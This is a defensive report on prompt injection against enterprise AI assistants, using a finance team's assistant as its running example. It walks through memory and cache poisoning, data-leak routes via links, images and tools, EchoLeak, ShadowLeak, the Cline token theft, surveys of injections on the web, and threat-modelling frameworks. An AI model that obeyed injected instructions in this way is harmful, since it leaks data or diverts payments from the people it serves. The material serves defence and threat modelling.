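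Deletion depends on somebody noticing the problem. Microsoft advises users to review their assistant's saved memories and remove any they don't recognise, which is sensible for a person with twenty memories but hard for a finance department with thousands. Deleting only the original poisoned note may also leave copies in place, because agents write new notes about what they have done, including what the poisoned note made them do. With the improved injections, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that 37% to 63% of the sessions that retrieved any poison retrieved at least one of these later copies.

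Recording provenance also helps here. If each note lists every source that influenced it, the company can remove everything that came from the impostor's email in one operation. This fails if the model wrote a note without copying the record over. It can also remove too much, since a note that combined the impostor's email with ten genuine ones will be deleted too. Motwani cites an earlier benchmark, MemSecBench, in which repairs often deleted harmless memories along with the malicious entry.

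When users share an assistant's memory, an instruction injected during one person's session can affect the others. *Zombie Agents* describes an IT support assistant that reads a malicious troubleshooting page while working on one employee's ticket, saves a note, and later copies parts of another employee's ticket to an outsider. Giving each user a separate memory would confine the damage to the first employee. However, there is little evidence on how readily poisoned memories spread between users. Dash and colleagues did not test shared memories, and Leong's experiment with a shared store did not show poison passing from one user to another. The case for separation rests mainly on the ordinary security principle that people should not be able to write to each other's files without permission.

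Separation also means that every clerk has to teach the assistant the same things. The finance team could instead store different kinds of information in different places. Each clerk's memory would hold that clerk's working preferences, and bank details would stay in the supplier record, where the company already controls who can change them. The assistant would always look up Hallam's account there rather than rely on a note.

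### Cached computations

Reusing a cache normally adds no risk. If two requests begin with the same text, the model would compute the same numbers for that text each time, so the software can save them from the first request and reuse them in the second. Problems arise when software keeps the numbers after dropping some of the text they were computed from, or supplies them to a request they don't belong to. Researchers demonstrated both in 2026, mostly in laboratory systems and under far more favourable conditions than an attacker emailing an accounts department would have.

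*Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image can keep influencing a model after the software has removed it. The cache for later parts of the conversation still holds numbers that the model computed while the image was visible. In the strongest case, the model gave the attacker's chosen answer about 90% of the time. The researchers had full access to the model, which had 8 billion parameters, and designed the image for this purpose. They built on an earlier attack by Schlarmann and Hein, which was not designed to survive removal and never worked once the image was gone. The effect disappeared when the researchers replaced the cache with one computed from a clean image and the same conversation text, which suggests a remedy. But recomputing the cache takes time and can make the model less accurate on long problems.

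*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks via Reused KV Cache of Reasoning* (Zhu, Jung and Szyller, 2026) describes an attack that needs only an ordinary user's access, but it works only on a system that saves the cached reasoning from one user's question and reuses it for other users who ask something similar. In a realistic version of such a system, the attack produced the attacker's chosen answer up to 46% of the time on small open models. An injection detector flagged only 1% of the saved responses, because the text was harmless and the influence was in the cached numbers. Few companies are likely to run a system like this today, but checking the saved text won't be enough for those that consider it.

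Other work concerns errors in the cache itself. In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) simulated hardware faults that change a single bit. In 13 of the 16 positions they tried, the model produced different but still fluent text, so nobody would notice the error without a clean copy for comparison. They did not show that an attacker could cause such a fault in a working cache. A checksum, a short number that changes if the data changes, detects the damage with almost no overhead. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (2026) demonstrates a failure between customers, in which a shared cache supplied correct numbers from a different origin. It fixes this by tying each cached result to a record of its origin.

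The evidence from commercial services is about privacy. *LaCache* (2026) cites several studies in which outsiders learned something about other customers' prompts by timing the replies, because a service answers faster when it already has part of the work in its cache. These leaks do not plant an instruction. For the finance team, the notes in the assistant's memory are a much more pressing concern. If the team rents its model, it can't inspect the cache, but it can ask the provider whether customers share one and how the provider keeps their data apart.

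## How does an injected instruction become a data leak or an unauthorised action?

The accounts assistant's model only produces text and cannot send a file or move money itself. An injected instruction does no harm until a person or another program acts on that text, whether the instruction arrived in this morning's email or came from a note the assistant saved three weeks ago. That person or program is usually doing routine work, with privileges the attacker lacks.

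### Routes out of a model

The simplest route is text that a person reads. Suppose the impostor's email leads the assistant to tell the clerk that it has verified Hallam Paper's new bank account. The clerk believes it and releases the payment on the clerk's own authority, so the payment system records a normal approval. In some companies, software rather than a person reads the model's verdict, for example to approve an advertisement. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported in 2026 that it had found a web page with injected text meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

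The text may also contain a link. A web address can carry data, so when someone clicks a link, their browser may send that data to whoever runs the site, as it would for any other link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes such a flaw, which outside researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, in February 2024. An injected email could make Copilot gather information from the user's inbox and put it into a link in a form the user couldn't see. Microsoft fixed the flaw that July. Amazon dealt with a similar weakness in its Amazon Q assistant by no longer displaying links.

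An image can leak data without a click, because the chat window or browser normally fetches it as soon as the reply appears, using the employee's own connection. Whoever runs the server that receives the request can read the requested address. Link previews work in much the same way, except that a server belonging to the chat provider often makes the request.

When the model calls a tool, the surrounding program carries out the request using whatever credentials the company gave it. A tool that changes something, such as the one that drafts payments, can take an unauthorised action, but a tool that only reads can also leak data. For example, when an agent opens a web page, the page's owner learns what address it requested. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a demonstrated attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when it was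 connected to a user's Gmail. An email with hidden instructions made the agent find sensitive data in the inbox and send it out in a web request. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring software might have had no record of it. Researchers reported the problem in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August.

Some agents also write code and run it in an interpreter or command shell. Unlike a tool that only looks up invoices, this code can do anything allowed by the account it runs under. If the accounts assistant adds up a spreadsheet with code that runs on the clerk's computer, that code may be able to open the clerk's other files. If the code runs in a sealed environment that contains only the spreadsheet and has no network connection, it can't reach those files or send anything out.

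Finally, an agent can pass work to a second agent, which uses its own privileges to carry it out. Suppose the accounts assistant cannot change supplier records but can ask a records agent to do so. The records agent then receives the impostor's request as an internal message from the accounts assistant. An administrator who checked each agent's permissions separately might find nothing wrong, even though the two agents together let the impostor change a supplier's bank details by email.

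### EchoLeak

In June 2025, the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Copilot answers employees' questions by searching the work material they can access. An outsider who sent an employee a single email could have obtained confidential data that Copilot retrieved for that employee. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* lists the material at risk as Outlook email, OneDrive storage, Office files, SharePoint sites and Teams chat history.

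"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to click on anything in the email or in Copilot's answer. The attack still required the employee to ask Copilot a question, and Copilot to retrieve the attacker's email while answering it. Those conditions are easily met in a company that encourages its staff to use Copilot every day.

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, used Aim Security's report to work out why Microsoft's safeguards had failed. There were three main kinds:

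- A classifier checked incoming material for injections, but it missed an email that read like ordinary business correspondence.
- An output filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, but it did not recognise every form a link can take.
- A browser rule allowed images to load only from approved addresses, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch material from other sites.

The first failure is unsurprising given the tests of filters. The other two have little to do with language models, and a web developer would recognise both. A list of approved destinations offers little protection if one of them forwards requests elsewhere. Microsoft's entry for the flaw, reproduced in the vulnerability database GCVE, puts it in a general category for programs that pass unsafe output to another component. SQL injection belongs to the same family.

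Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install, and published an advisory on 11 June. A copy of the advisory on exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the flaw as "fully mitigated" and not exploited. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft has also started to strip some links and images from external content. It reportedly lets companies restrict Copilot's use of outside messages, although Copilot may then miss information that an employee needs.

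Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind. It worked on a commercial product that thousands of businesses used, but Aim Security carried it out as a demonstration, and there is no known victim.

### A coding agent and a stolen publishing token

A case from February 2026 did affect outsiders, and it took a different route. Cline is a coding agent that developers install on their computers. Its makers had set up a second agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort problem reports filed by the public on the project's GitHub page. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, an unknown person reportedly injected instructions into the sorting agent and exploited a weakness in the project's build system, which gave the attacker credentials for publishing Cline's software.

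On 17 February, someone used a stolen token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's package on npm, a service that distributes software packages to developers. Cline's *Post-mortem* reports that the only change from the previous release was that the package installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, on the developer's computer. StepSecurity, a monitoring company, flagged the release within about 15 minutes, but Cline didn't publish a clean version and revoke the token until about eight hours after the release. Cline found no evidence that the attacker had exposed users' data.

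The attack relied on several ordinary components. Plushcap's *Post-mortem*, a summary of Cline's account, attributes the flaw to an automated workflow with badly configured permissions, which allowed an attacker to run code. The npm service accepted the release because the token was valid. Each developer's computer then ran the installer with that developer's rights. The developers who received OpenClaw never encountered the injected text, so filtering their own agents' input would not have helped.

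The unauthorised release and the stolen token are well established. The role of prompt injection is a little less certain, since the attacker only "reportedly" used it, according to the AI Incident Database. Adnan Khan, the researcher who published an account of the flaw, said he had tested it on a copy of the project, not on Cline's own repository.

The scale of the harm is also easy to exaggerate. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats another blog's figure of about 4,000 downloads. A download is not necessarily a separate machine, because automated systems install packages too, and one developer may install the same package several times. However, Cline's statement that the release contained no malicious code understates the problem. OSV's *MAL-2026-1380* (2026), an entry in a database of security problems, lists the package as malicious. OpenClaw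 itself may be harmless, but the attacker installed it on other people's computers without their consent and could have chosen something much worse.

The Hacker News (2026) reported that Cline then began publishing to npm with a temporary credential for each release, so there is no long-lived token to steal.

### Injections on the open web

EchoLeak and Cline show what a successful injection can do, but not how many people are attempting one. The public web is the easiest place to look for attempts, because anyone can search it. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, April 2026) reports a large search of this kind. The search covered about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which came to 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites).

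The researchers compiled a list of 3,963 phrases typical of injections, such as commands to disregard earlier instructions, and searched every page for them, finding 27,860 matches in Common Crawl. Many were harmless, since tutorials and news articles about prompt injection quote the same phrases. After reviewing the matches in groups and individually, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages (about eight in every million) across 285 hosts.

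They found another 3,312 injections through Censys and Shodan, two services that index machines connected to the internet. Because they searched those services specifically for the phrases, these results add variety to the collection but don't show how common injections are. The combined total is 15,387. The table shows what the injections seemed to be for, and some appear in more than one row.

| Apparent aim | Injections | Hosts |
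|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Find out whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the system's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source, review or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain confidential data | 13 | 10 |

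Most of these injections are part of a dispute between website owners and the companies whose programs collect their content. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed 80.6% of the injections on their own sites, and only 1.8% were in comments or other contributions from visitors. Of the 13 attempts to obtain data, nine were for a system prompt and four were for other secrets. But the disruptive group includes 157 injections containing commands, some of which would delete files or databases if an agent ran them.

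About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person looking at the page. Where an archive had a copy of the page from a year earlier, 65.8% of those copies already contained the injection.

Khodayari and colleagues then tested whether the injections worked. They chose 100, gave the pages containing them to 13 models in four formats, and asked for a summary each time. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Small models did so in 4.2% of runs and commercial ones in 0.6%. The injections succeeded in 3.9% of runs when the researchers stripped the page down to plain text and in 1.1% when they left its web formatting in place. Plain text contains no sign that a passage was invisible on the original page. The accounts assistant's software also strips the formatting from supplier emails, so its model lacks this information too.

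The low success rate is only mildly reassuring. The test produced only summaries, so it did not measure whether an agent with tools would have acted on the instruction. The rawest form of the original page had the lowest success rate, 0.2%, but about a quarter of those runs failed altogether, mainly because the page was too long for the model.

### What a search for phrases misses

A search for known phrases misses new wordings, disguised text, most languages other than English, and instructions inside images. Common Crawl also leaves out pages behind a login. A website can show its injection only to visitors that look like AI agents, in which case the archive will contain the harmless version. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and describe their count as a lower bound.

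The search method also affects some of the findings about style. The researchers searched for phrases that replace a model's task, so they were bound to find mostly injections of that type. They report that 99% of the injections tried to replace the task outright, and that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the collection. They suggest that defenders concentrate on these patterns first, which will help against the injections in the collection but perhaps not against others.

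These omissions are serious for a finance department. The search would have missed the impostor's polite email about Hallam Paper's bank account, or a similar request on a web page, because neither contains a phrase it looked for. Public archives also don't include business email. The search found only 13 attempts at data theft on the open web, but that doesn't show that such attempts are equally rare in company inboxes.

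Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), using its Gemini model to sort the matches before people reviewed them. It also found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and site owners trying to keep AI agents away. A small number of injections aimed to steal data or destroy files, and most of those looked like experiments. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025. Malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not give the counts, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

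### Criminal use

Better evidence of criminal interest comes from criminals' own forums. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 publication by the email security company Proofpoint, describes tools for sale on closed forums, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools generate emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages that contain hidden instructions. Some samples try to make an assistant send financial files to the attacker. Calendar invitations are a particular concern because some calendars add them automatically, so an assistant may read one before the user has seen it.

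The sale of an attack tool does not prove that anyone has used it to steal. Proofpoint called the techniques experimental and had not seen criminals use them regularly or on a large scale. It doubted that one of the PDF samples would work, because an agent might never read the part of the file that held the instruction. It also suggested that uptake was slow because tricking people still works very well. A criminal who can get a clerk to change Hallam's bank details with an ordinary fraudulent email has little reason to learn how to deceive the clerk's AI assistant.

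Security companies have also found live attempts. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that Zscaler discovered. One used a fake documentation page for programmers, which told coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a licence key. The other imitated a cryptocurrency service and told agents that the imitation was genuine. The first site also tried to deceive human programmers, so the injection extended an ordinary scam to AI agents.

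Zscaler sent its own test agent to the sites, using 26 models. Four of the models made the payment. Two others classified the imitation site as legitimate, but neither did so when Zscaler gave it the real site for comparison. These results come from a test environment, and Zscaler reported no victims.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* covers ten more injections, collected by the security company Forcepoint. The attackers' aims included fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys. Forcepoint's Mayur Sewani said that "the impact scales with AI privilege" and that a browser assistant that can only summarise pages is low-risk. An injected page that is only a nuisance to one company could therefore cost money at another whose agent can make payments.

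Legitimate businesses also attempt prompt injection. Microsoft counted companies trying to plant recommendations in assistants' memories. Few injection attempts have led to a documented loss. Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* (May 2026) reported only a handful of confirmed victims. Darktrace sells email security, so it had no obvious reason to understate the number.

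### Why confirmed losses are a poor guide to the total

The true number of losses is probably higher, because a company may not notice a successful attack. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen at most a broken image, and the attacker's email could include an instruction for Copilot not to mention it as a source. In ShadowLeak, the request that carried the data never passed through the company's network, so the network team would not have seen it.

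A company that does notice a loss may misidentify the cause. Suppose the accounts assistant drafts a payment to the impostor and the clerk releases it. The finance team will probably discover this when Hallam Paper complains that its invoice is unpaid. The records will show a payment that the company's own software prepared and an employee approved, which looks like a clerical error or a familiar kind of invoice fraud. To establish that an injection was responsible, an investigator would need the original email, the text the model received, and the tool calls that followed. Many companies won't have kept all of these, and a company that works out what happened has little to gain from publicising it.

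For the same reason, a supplier's statement that it knows of no exploitation is only limited evidence that none occurred. Microsoft was well placed to examine its own service's records, so its statement about EchoLeak deserves some weight. But Microsoft did not explain in the advisory what it checked, or whether a theft would have looked different from normal use in its logs.

None of this proves there are many hidden victims. The lack of reports could also mean that attacks are rare, either because ordinary fraud is easier, as Proofpoint suggests, or because most attempts fail.

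Demonstrations continue to appear, but however many there are, they can't show how many criminals have tried the same attacks or how many companies were set up in a way that would have let them succeed. Researchers choose a promising target, work on it for as long as they like, and publish when they succeed. For example, The Hacker News described CoSnitch, a group of flaws in the consumer version of Copilot that researchers reported to Microsoft in December 2025 and Microsoft patched in August 2026. The researchers found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Their demonstration establishes only that an attack was possible on that product before the fix.

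Severity scores rate how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow. They are sometimes mistaken for the missing data on how often harm occurs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. The exploitDog page on EchoLeak also shows a separate estimate, about 0.7%, of the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw in the near future. That estimate means little for a flaw Microsoft has already fixed, but it shows that a severe flaw can be unlikely to be exploited. To measure how often harm occurs, investigators would need to follow a known number of companies over a known period, with logs good enough to identify successful injections.

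## What should a company's threat model for injected instructions include?

Without reliable figures on losses, a company has to judge its exposure from the way its own system works. A threat model organises that judgement by setting out what the company wants to protect, who might attack it, what access those people have, and which trust boundaries their material crosses. A trust boundary is a point where data passes from someone with less authority to a part of the system with more. Hallam Paper's email crosses one when it enters the accounts assistant's context.

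### What a model of hostile prompts leaves out

The simplest threat model for a chatbot has one attacker, a user who types something hostile. The company wants to protect the chatbot's behaviour, the attacker's only access is the chat box, and the only trust boundary is between the chat box and the model. A filter at that boundary covers most of what can go wrong for a public chatbot with no tools, memory or outside documents.

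A company's threat model should include emails, the description fields on invoices and everything else a tool returns, as well as hostile prompts. The person at the accounts assistant's chat box is a clerk whom the company already trusts to release payments, and the impostor never uses the chat box. The model should also account for time, because the false account number has already been in the assistant's memory for three weeks when the clerk makes a harmless request to pay Hallam. It should cover the assistant's actions too, since a filter that looks for hostile wording does not check whether the company owes £1,840 to the holder of a particular bank account.

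Besides the assistant's behaviour, the finance team has to protect the company's money, confidential invoices and contracts, the supplier record that holds bank details, and the logs it would need to investigate a theft. The supplier record needs its own entry in the threat model because other checks rely on it.

### Who could write to the assistant, and with what access

Anyone who knows a company's email address can write to it as often as they like. Such an outsider chooses the characters in the message, but can't choose token IDs or see the filter's score, and usually can't read the assistant's reply.

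A genuine supplier such as Hallam has more access. It knows its own invoice numbers and probably the clerk's name, and it may be able to fill in fields on the invoices it submits. A criminal who takes over Hallam's mailbox gains all of this. The criminal's emails will also pass any check on the sender's address, so the company should not treat a known address as proof of who is writing.

Insiders differ in what they can gain from injection. A clerk who can type requests, save notes and release payments can misuse those powers without injecting anything. Injection becomes useful to the clerk when the assistant can do something the clerk can't, such as read another department's contracts, or when the log would record the act under the assistant's name. An administrator can edit the system prompt and the tools' permissions directly, so the company needs the same controls on administrators as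 on anyone else who runs its systems.

Other customers of the same model provider should have no way to put text into the assistant's context. Researchers have shown that one customer can sometimes learn about another's prompts by timing replies, and that shared caches can mix up data in laboratory systems. The threat model should assume that other customers have only this much access.

Whoever controls a compromised tool can put anything into its results and read whatever the model sends it. They can also change the tool's description, which the model reads when choosing a tool. They don't hold the credentials for the payment system, but they can try to make the model use them. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives the example of a code-hosting tool whose output suggests further steps, which the agent then carries out with its own credentials.

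### A threat model for the accounts assistant

The table assumes that the finance team rents its model, runs its own filter on incoming mail and stores the assistant's notes itself.

| Part of the system | Who can write there | What the mail filter checks | What could go wrong | Control | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Anyone with the email address; suppliers, through invoice fields; clerks | The words of each email, but not invoice fields | The assistant treats an impostor's request as Hallam's | Confirm new bank details by calling a number already on file | A clerk who skips the call |
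| Tokens | The provider's software; outsiders only through the characters they send | Characters, not the final token sequence | Part of an email becomes a message boundary | The provider encodes message text separately from the template | Emails that only sound like the clerk |
| Session state | Everyone whose text is in the conversation; the model, through summaries | Emails on arrival, but not summaries of them | A summary preserves an instruction after the email has gone | Start a new session for each supplier | Instructions that take effect within one session |
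| Saved memory | The model, at the request of anyone whose text it reads; clerks; administrators | Nothing | The assistant uses a false account number weeks later | Record each note's source; keep bank details out of notes | Notes that lost their source; false notes that a clerk approved |
| Tools | The tool's supplier; anyone who breaks into it; anyone whose data it returns | Nothing | A tool's result makes the assistant misuse another tool | Give each tool only the permissions it needs; review changes to tools | Harmful use of a permission the task requires |
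| Outputs | The model, under the influence of every other row | Nothing | A payment goes to the wrong account; a link or image carries data out | Compare each payment with the supplier record; block outside links and images | An error in the supplier record; a clerk who believes a false statement |

The company could extend its filter to tool results, saved notes and replies. That would fill the gaps in the third column, but the filter would still check only wording.

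The rows also depend on one another. The control on outputs compares a payment with the supplier record, so it fails if the impostor can get that record changed. Connecting the assistant to a records agent that can edit suppliers' details would make that possible, and the fraudulent payment would then pass the check.

*A Layered Risk and Controls Framework for Prompt Injection* divides the path through an enterprise AI tool into ten layers. It concludes that no single layer can eliminate injection and that companies should explicitly accept the remaining risk. For the finance team, a manager with authority over the money should therefore agree to each entry in the last column, because otherwise the blame will probably fall on the clerk who released the payment.

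### Ranking the entries

A common method is to score each entry's likelihood and consequence and multiply the two. The result can mislead when nobody knows the likelihoods. Suppose that injected junk wastes £20 of a clerk's time every week, and that the company has a 2% chance each year of losing a £40,000 payment. The junk ranks higher because its expected annual loss is 52 × £20 = £1,040, compared with 0.02 × £40,000 = £800 for the payment. If the chance of losing the payment is really 10%, its expected loss is £4,000 and the order reverses. These numbers are invented, but a company could not tell from the published evidence on incidents whether 2% or 10% was nearer the truth.

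Consequences are easier to judge than likelihood because they depend largely on permissions that the company sets. It makes sense to rank entries first by the worst action each could lead to, whether the company could reverse that action, and how soon anyone would notice. David C's test, which is to work out what an attacker could do with direct access to the same tools, gives an upper limit on the consequences. The company can then order entries with similar consequences by rough likelihood. An attack is more likely if many people can attempt it, if it needs little skill, and if criminals already do something similar by other means.

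Of the four threats to the accounts assistant, a false change of bank details ranks first. It could divert a large sum, the team might not notice until Hallam complained, and criminals already email false bank details to human clerks. A poisoned note is nearly as serious if the assistant takes account numbers from memory, but much less so if its notes hold only mailbox preferences. A forged message boundary could divert the same payment, though a polite email may work without one. Another tenant might in principle divert it by corrupting a shared cache, but this ranks last because it would need a failure that researchers have produced mainly in laboratory systems.

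*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) cites a test for data theft risk from Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term prompt injection. An attacker can steal data only if the system takes in untrusted input, has access to sensitive data and can communicate externally. An AI accounts assistant has to read suppliers' emails and company records, so the finance team should concentrate on the ways data can leave. The test doesn't cover fraud, which requires only untrusted input and a tool that drafts payments.

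### What a company must leave to its provider

A company that rents its model can't control every row. The provider decides how the tokenizer handles markers in an email, how to train the model to rank its sources, and how to keep one customer's cached computations apart from another's. The provider is therefore responsible for the tokens row, the cached part of session state, and almost everything about other tenants.

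The company should ask its provider whether message text can ever become a reserved token, whether customers share a cache, how long the service keeps conversations, and how much notice the provider gives before it changes a model. It should record the date of each answer, because an update can make the answer wrong.

Tools, permissions, approvals and the supplier record remain the company's responsibility whichever model it rents. Brodt and colleagues sort 21 kinds of defence by where a developer has to install them. One changes the model, four work on its inputs or outputs, and the other 16 change the architecture around the model or operate outside the application. A customer can put most of the 16 in place without touching the model, though a few, such as giving data different vectors from instructions, would need the provider's help. The count doesn't measure how well the defences work.

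Responsibility is less clear when the provider supplies memory, email connections or a filter along with the model. If the finance team used the provider's built-in memory, the team could choose whether to switch it on, but the provider would decide whether each note carried a record of its source. If the arrangement failed, the company would still lose the payment, though it might later recover money under the contract. Every entry that a company assigns to its provider should therefore have a backup that the company runs itself, such as a payment check that doesn't depend on what the model read.

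### The OWASP lists

Published frameworks can help a company find entries it has missed. They differ in what they organise and in how much evidence supports them.

OWASP's list for language-model applications ranks ten types of risk. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's account of the new edition, a vote by practitioners counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data for one-quarter. OWASP took 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Advait Patel, a cloud security engineer, told ReversingLabs that the vote reflects what practitioners worry about, while the incident data shows what has caused real harm. His description overstates what the data shows, because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in software rather than harm such as stolen payments.

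The practitioners' vote and the incident data differed most on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the data. It belongs in the outputs row because a clerk may act on a false statement from the assistant, whether an attacker or an ordinary mistake caused it.

A company shouldn't adopt OWASP's ranking as its own. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to tenth, although the entry now covers programs that automatically fetch outside material mentioned in a model's reply. If a company's assistant displays images from the web, this may be one of the first problems to fix.

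OWASP's list for applications treats the model as a component. Its separate list for agents that act on their own, from December 2025, has ten entries: goal hijacking, tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of human trust, and rogue agents. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the project, illustrates the entry on human trust with a case much like the accounts assistant's, in which a poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets company policy, and a finance employee approves the fraudulent payment.

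The agent list rests mainly on expert judgement. OWASP (2025) said over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed. In their launch statement, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) name an incident for six of the ten entries, but some of these, including EchoLeak, were researchers' demonstrations. Neither list has a separate entry for forged message boundaries. *Input threats*, part of another OWASP guide, comes closest by listing manipulation of agents' message structure separately from prompt injection.

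### NIST's taxonomy and MITRE ATLAS

The US standards institute NIST published its current taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues), in March 2025. According to the OECD's summary, it classifies attacks by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The goal may be to violate a system's availability, integrity or privacy. In these terms, the impostor's email is an attack on integrity by someone with email access and little knowledge of the model. The taxonomy covers direct and indirect injection, supply chains and agents, and it describes the limits of each mitigation. It draws on a literature review, expert consultation and the team's own research. It predates the 2026 experiments on role spoofing and long-term memory, and a taxonomy of this kind doesn't show a company which attack to deal with first.

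*ATLAS* (2026), from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, catalogues the aims and techniques of people who attack AI systems. Its September 2025 edition contained 66 techniques and 33 case studies. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), each technique has a grade for the evidence behind it. "Feasible", for example, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades make ATLAS the most open of these frameworks about its evidence, but they don't measure how often attackers use a technique. A general catalogue also can't identify which data determine a payment in a particular company.

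The frameworks agree on much, but some of the same people worked on them. Apostol Vassilev and Hyrum Anderson, who co-wrote the NIST taxonomy, sat on the expert review board for OWASP's agent list. So did Michael Bargury of Zenity, a security company that helped MITRE develop ATLAS's techniques for agents. The frameworks' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

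### The promptware kill chain

A kill chain describes an attack as a series of stages, so that defenders can look for the best place to interrupt it. Brodt and colleagues propose seven stages for "promptware", their name for prompts that behave like malicious software:

1. Initial access: the injected text enters the model's context.
2. Privilege escalation: the text gets the model past its safety training or other restrictions.
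3. Reconnaissance: the model reveals which data and tools are within reach.
4. Persistence: the instruction survives in memory or in stored documents.
5. Command and control: the attacker sends the compromised system new instructions.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other users, agents or systems.
7. Actions on objective: the attacker steals data, takes money or does other damage.

They applied this scheme to 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026. None of the three from 2023 went through four or more stages, but seven of the 12 from 2024 did, and so did 15 of the 21 since then. No attack went through more than five stages. Only two gave the attacker continuing control through prompts alone.

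Brodt and colleagues conclude that prompt injection has developed into a way of delivering malware in several steps. Their cases show that researchers can link these steps together on commercial products. The cases are weaker evidence of what criminals do, because many are demonstrations and the team selected prominent ones, which are likely to be elaborate.

An attack with few stages can be as harmful as one with many. The impostor needs only three: the email enters the context, the false note persists, and the assistant drafts the payment. The impostor doesn't need to escalate privileges because drafting payments is already the assistant's job. Brodt and colleagues allow for such cases, describing the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy".

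Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), in an essay also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, advise defenders to assume that attackers will gain initial access and to break the chain at a later stage. The finance team could break it at persistence by making sure that account numbers never come from notes.

### Logic-layer prompt control injection

*Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (Atta, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) proposes a separate category for instructions that an attacker plants in memory, a document store or a tool's output, and that take effect only when some later condition is met. The steps are injection, storage, trigger and execution. *Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) formally defines the attack, with functions for how the attacker plants the instruction, what triggers it, how well the instruction avoids detection and how much damage it does. The false note about Hallam's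 account is similar, because it does nothing until the next invoice arrives.

This probably doesn't need its own category, because OWASP's entry on memory poisoning and the persistence stage of the kill chain already cover most of it. Thinking about triggers is still useful, because it makes a company more likely to check notes when its software retrieves them as well as when it saves them.

Atta and colleagues' test results are too inconsistent to use for setting priorities. They ran about 1,700 tests on five models and reported that up to 49% of the attacks executed, but their own table gives 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They reported an overall failure rate of 43%, but the counts in the table work out to 38%. They counted ambiguous responses as passes for Claude but not for Mixtral. They gave 84.94% both as the share of attacks ChatGPT blocked and as the share their proposed defences blocked.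 They also reported triggering an invoice-approval step on the chatbot platform Poe, but a chatbot can output an approval without approving anything in a payment system.

### Does a longer threat model reduce risk?

One objection is that a longer threat model may only produce a longer checklist. OWASP's *AI Exchange* runs to 384 pages, and OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications has an appendix that maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks. *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Trent, 2026) translates every agent risk into controls, detection ideas and governance checkpoints. Vassilev's presentation on the NIST taxonomy lists support for compliance-checking products among the benefits of the new edition. A company could buy such a product, pass every check and still let its assistant change Hallam's bank details because of an email, and the staff filling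 in the forms would have less time to fix that problem.

In *MITRE ATLAS* (2026), the consultancy Thoughtworks warns of the opposite problem, that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook risks or reduce them to "a checkbox exercise". A framework can help a team notice a risk, but the team still needs a reason to deal with one risk before another.

A threat model should trace how data reaches actions that could do serious harm. For example, the finance team starts with the release of a payment and works backwards. A payment has an amount, a payee and an account number. For each of these, the team asks where the software gets the value, who can change it there, and what checks it on the way.

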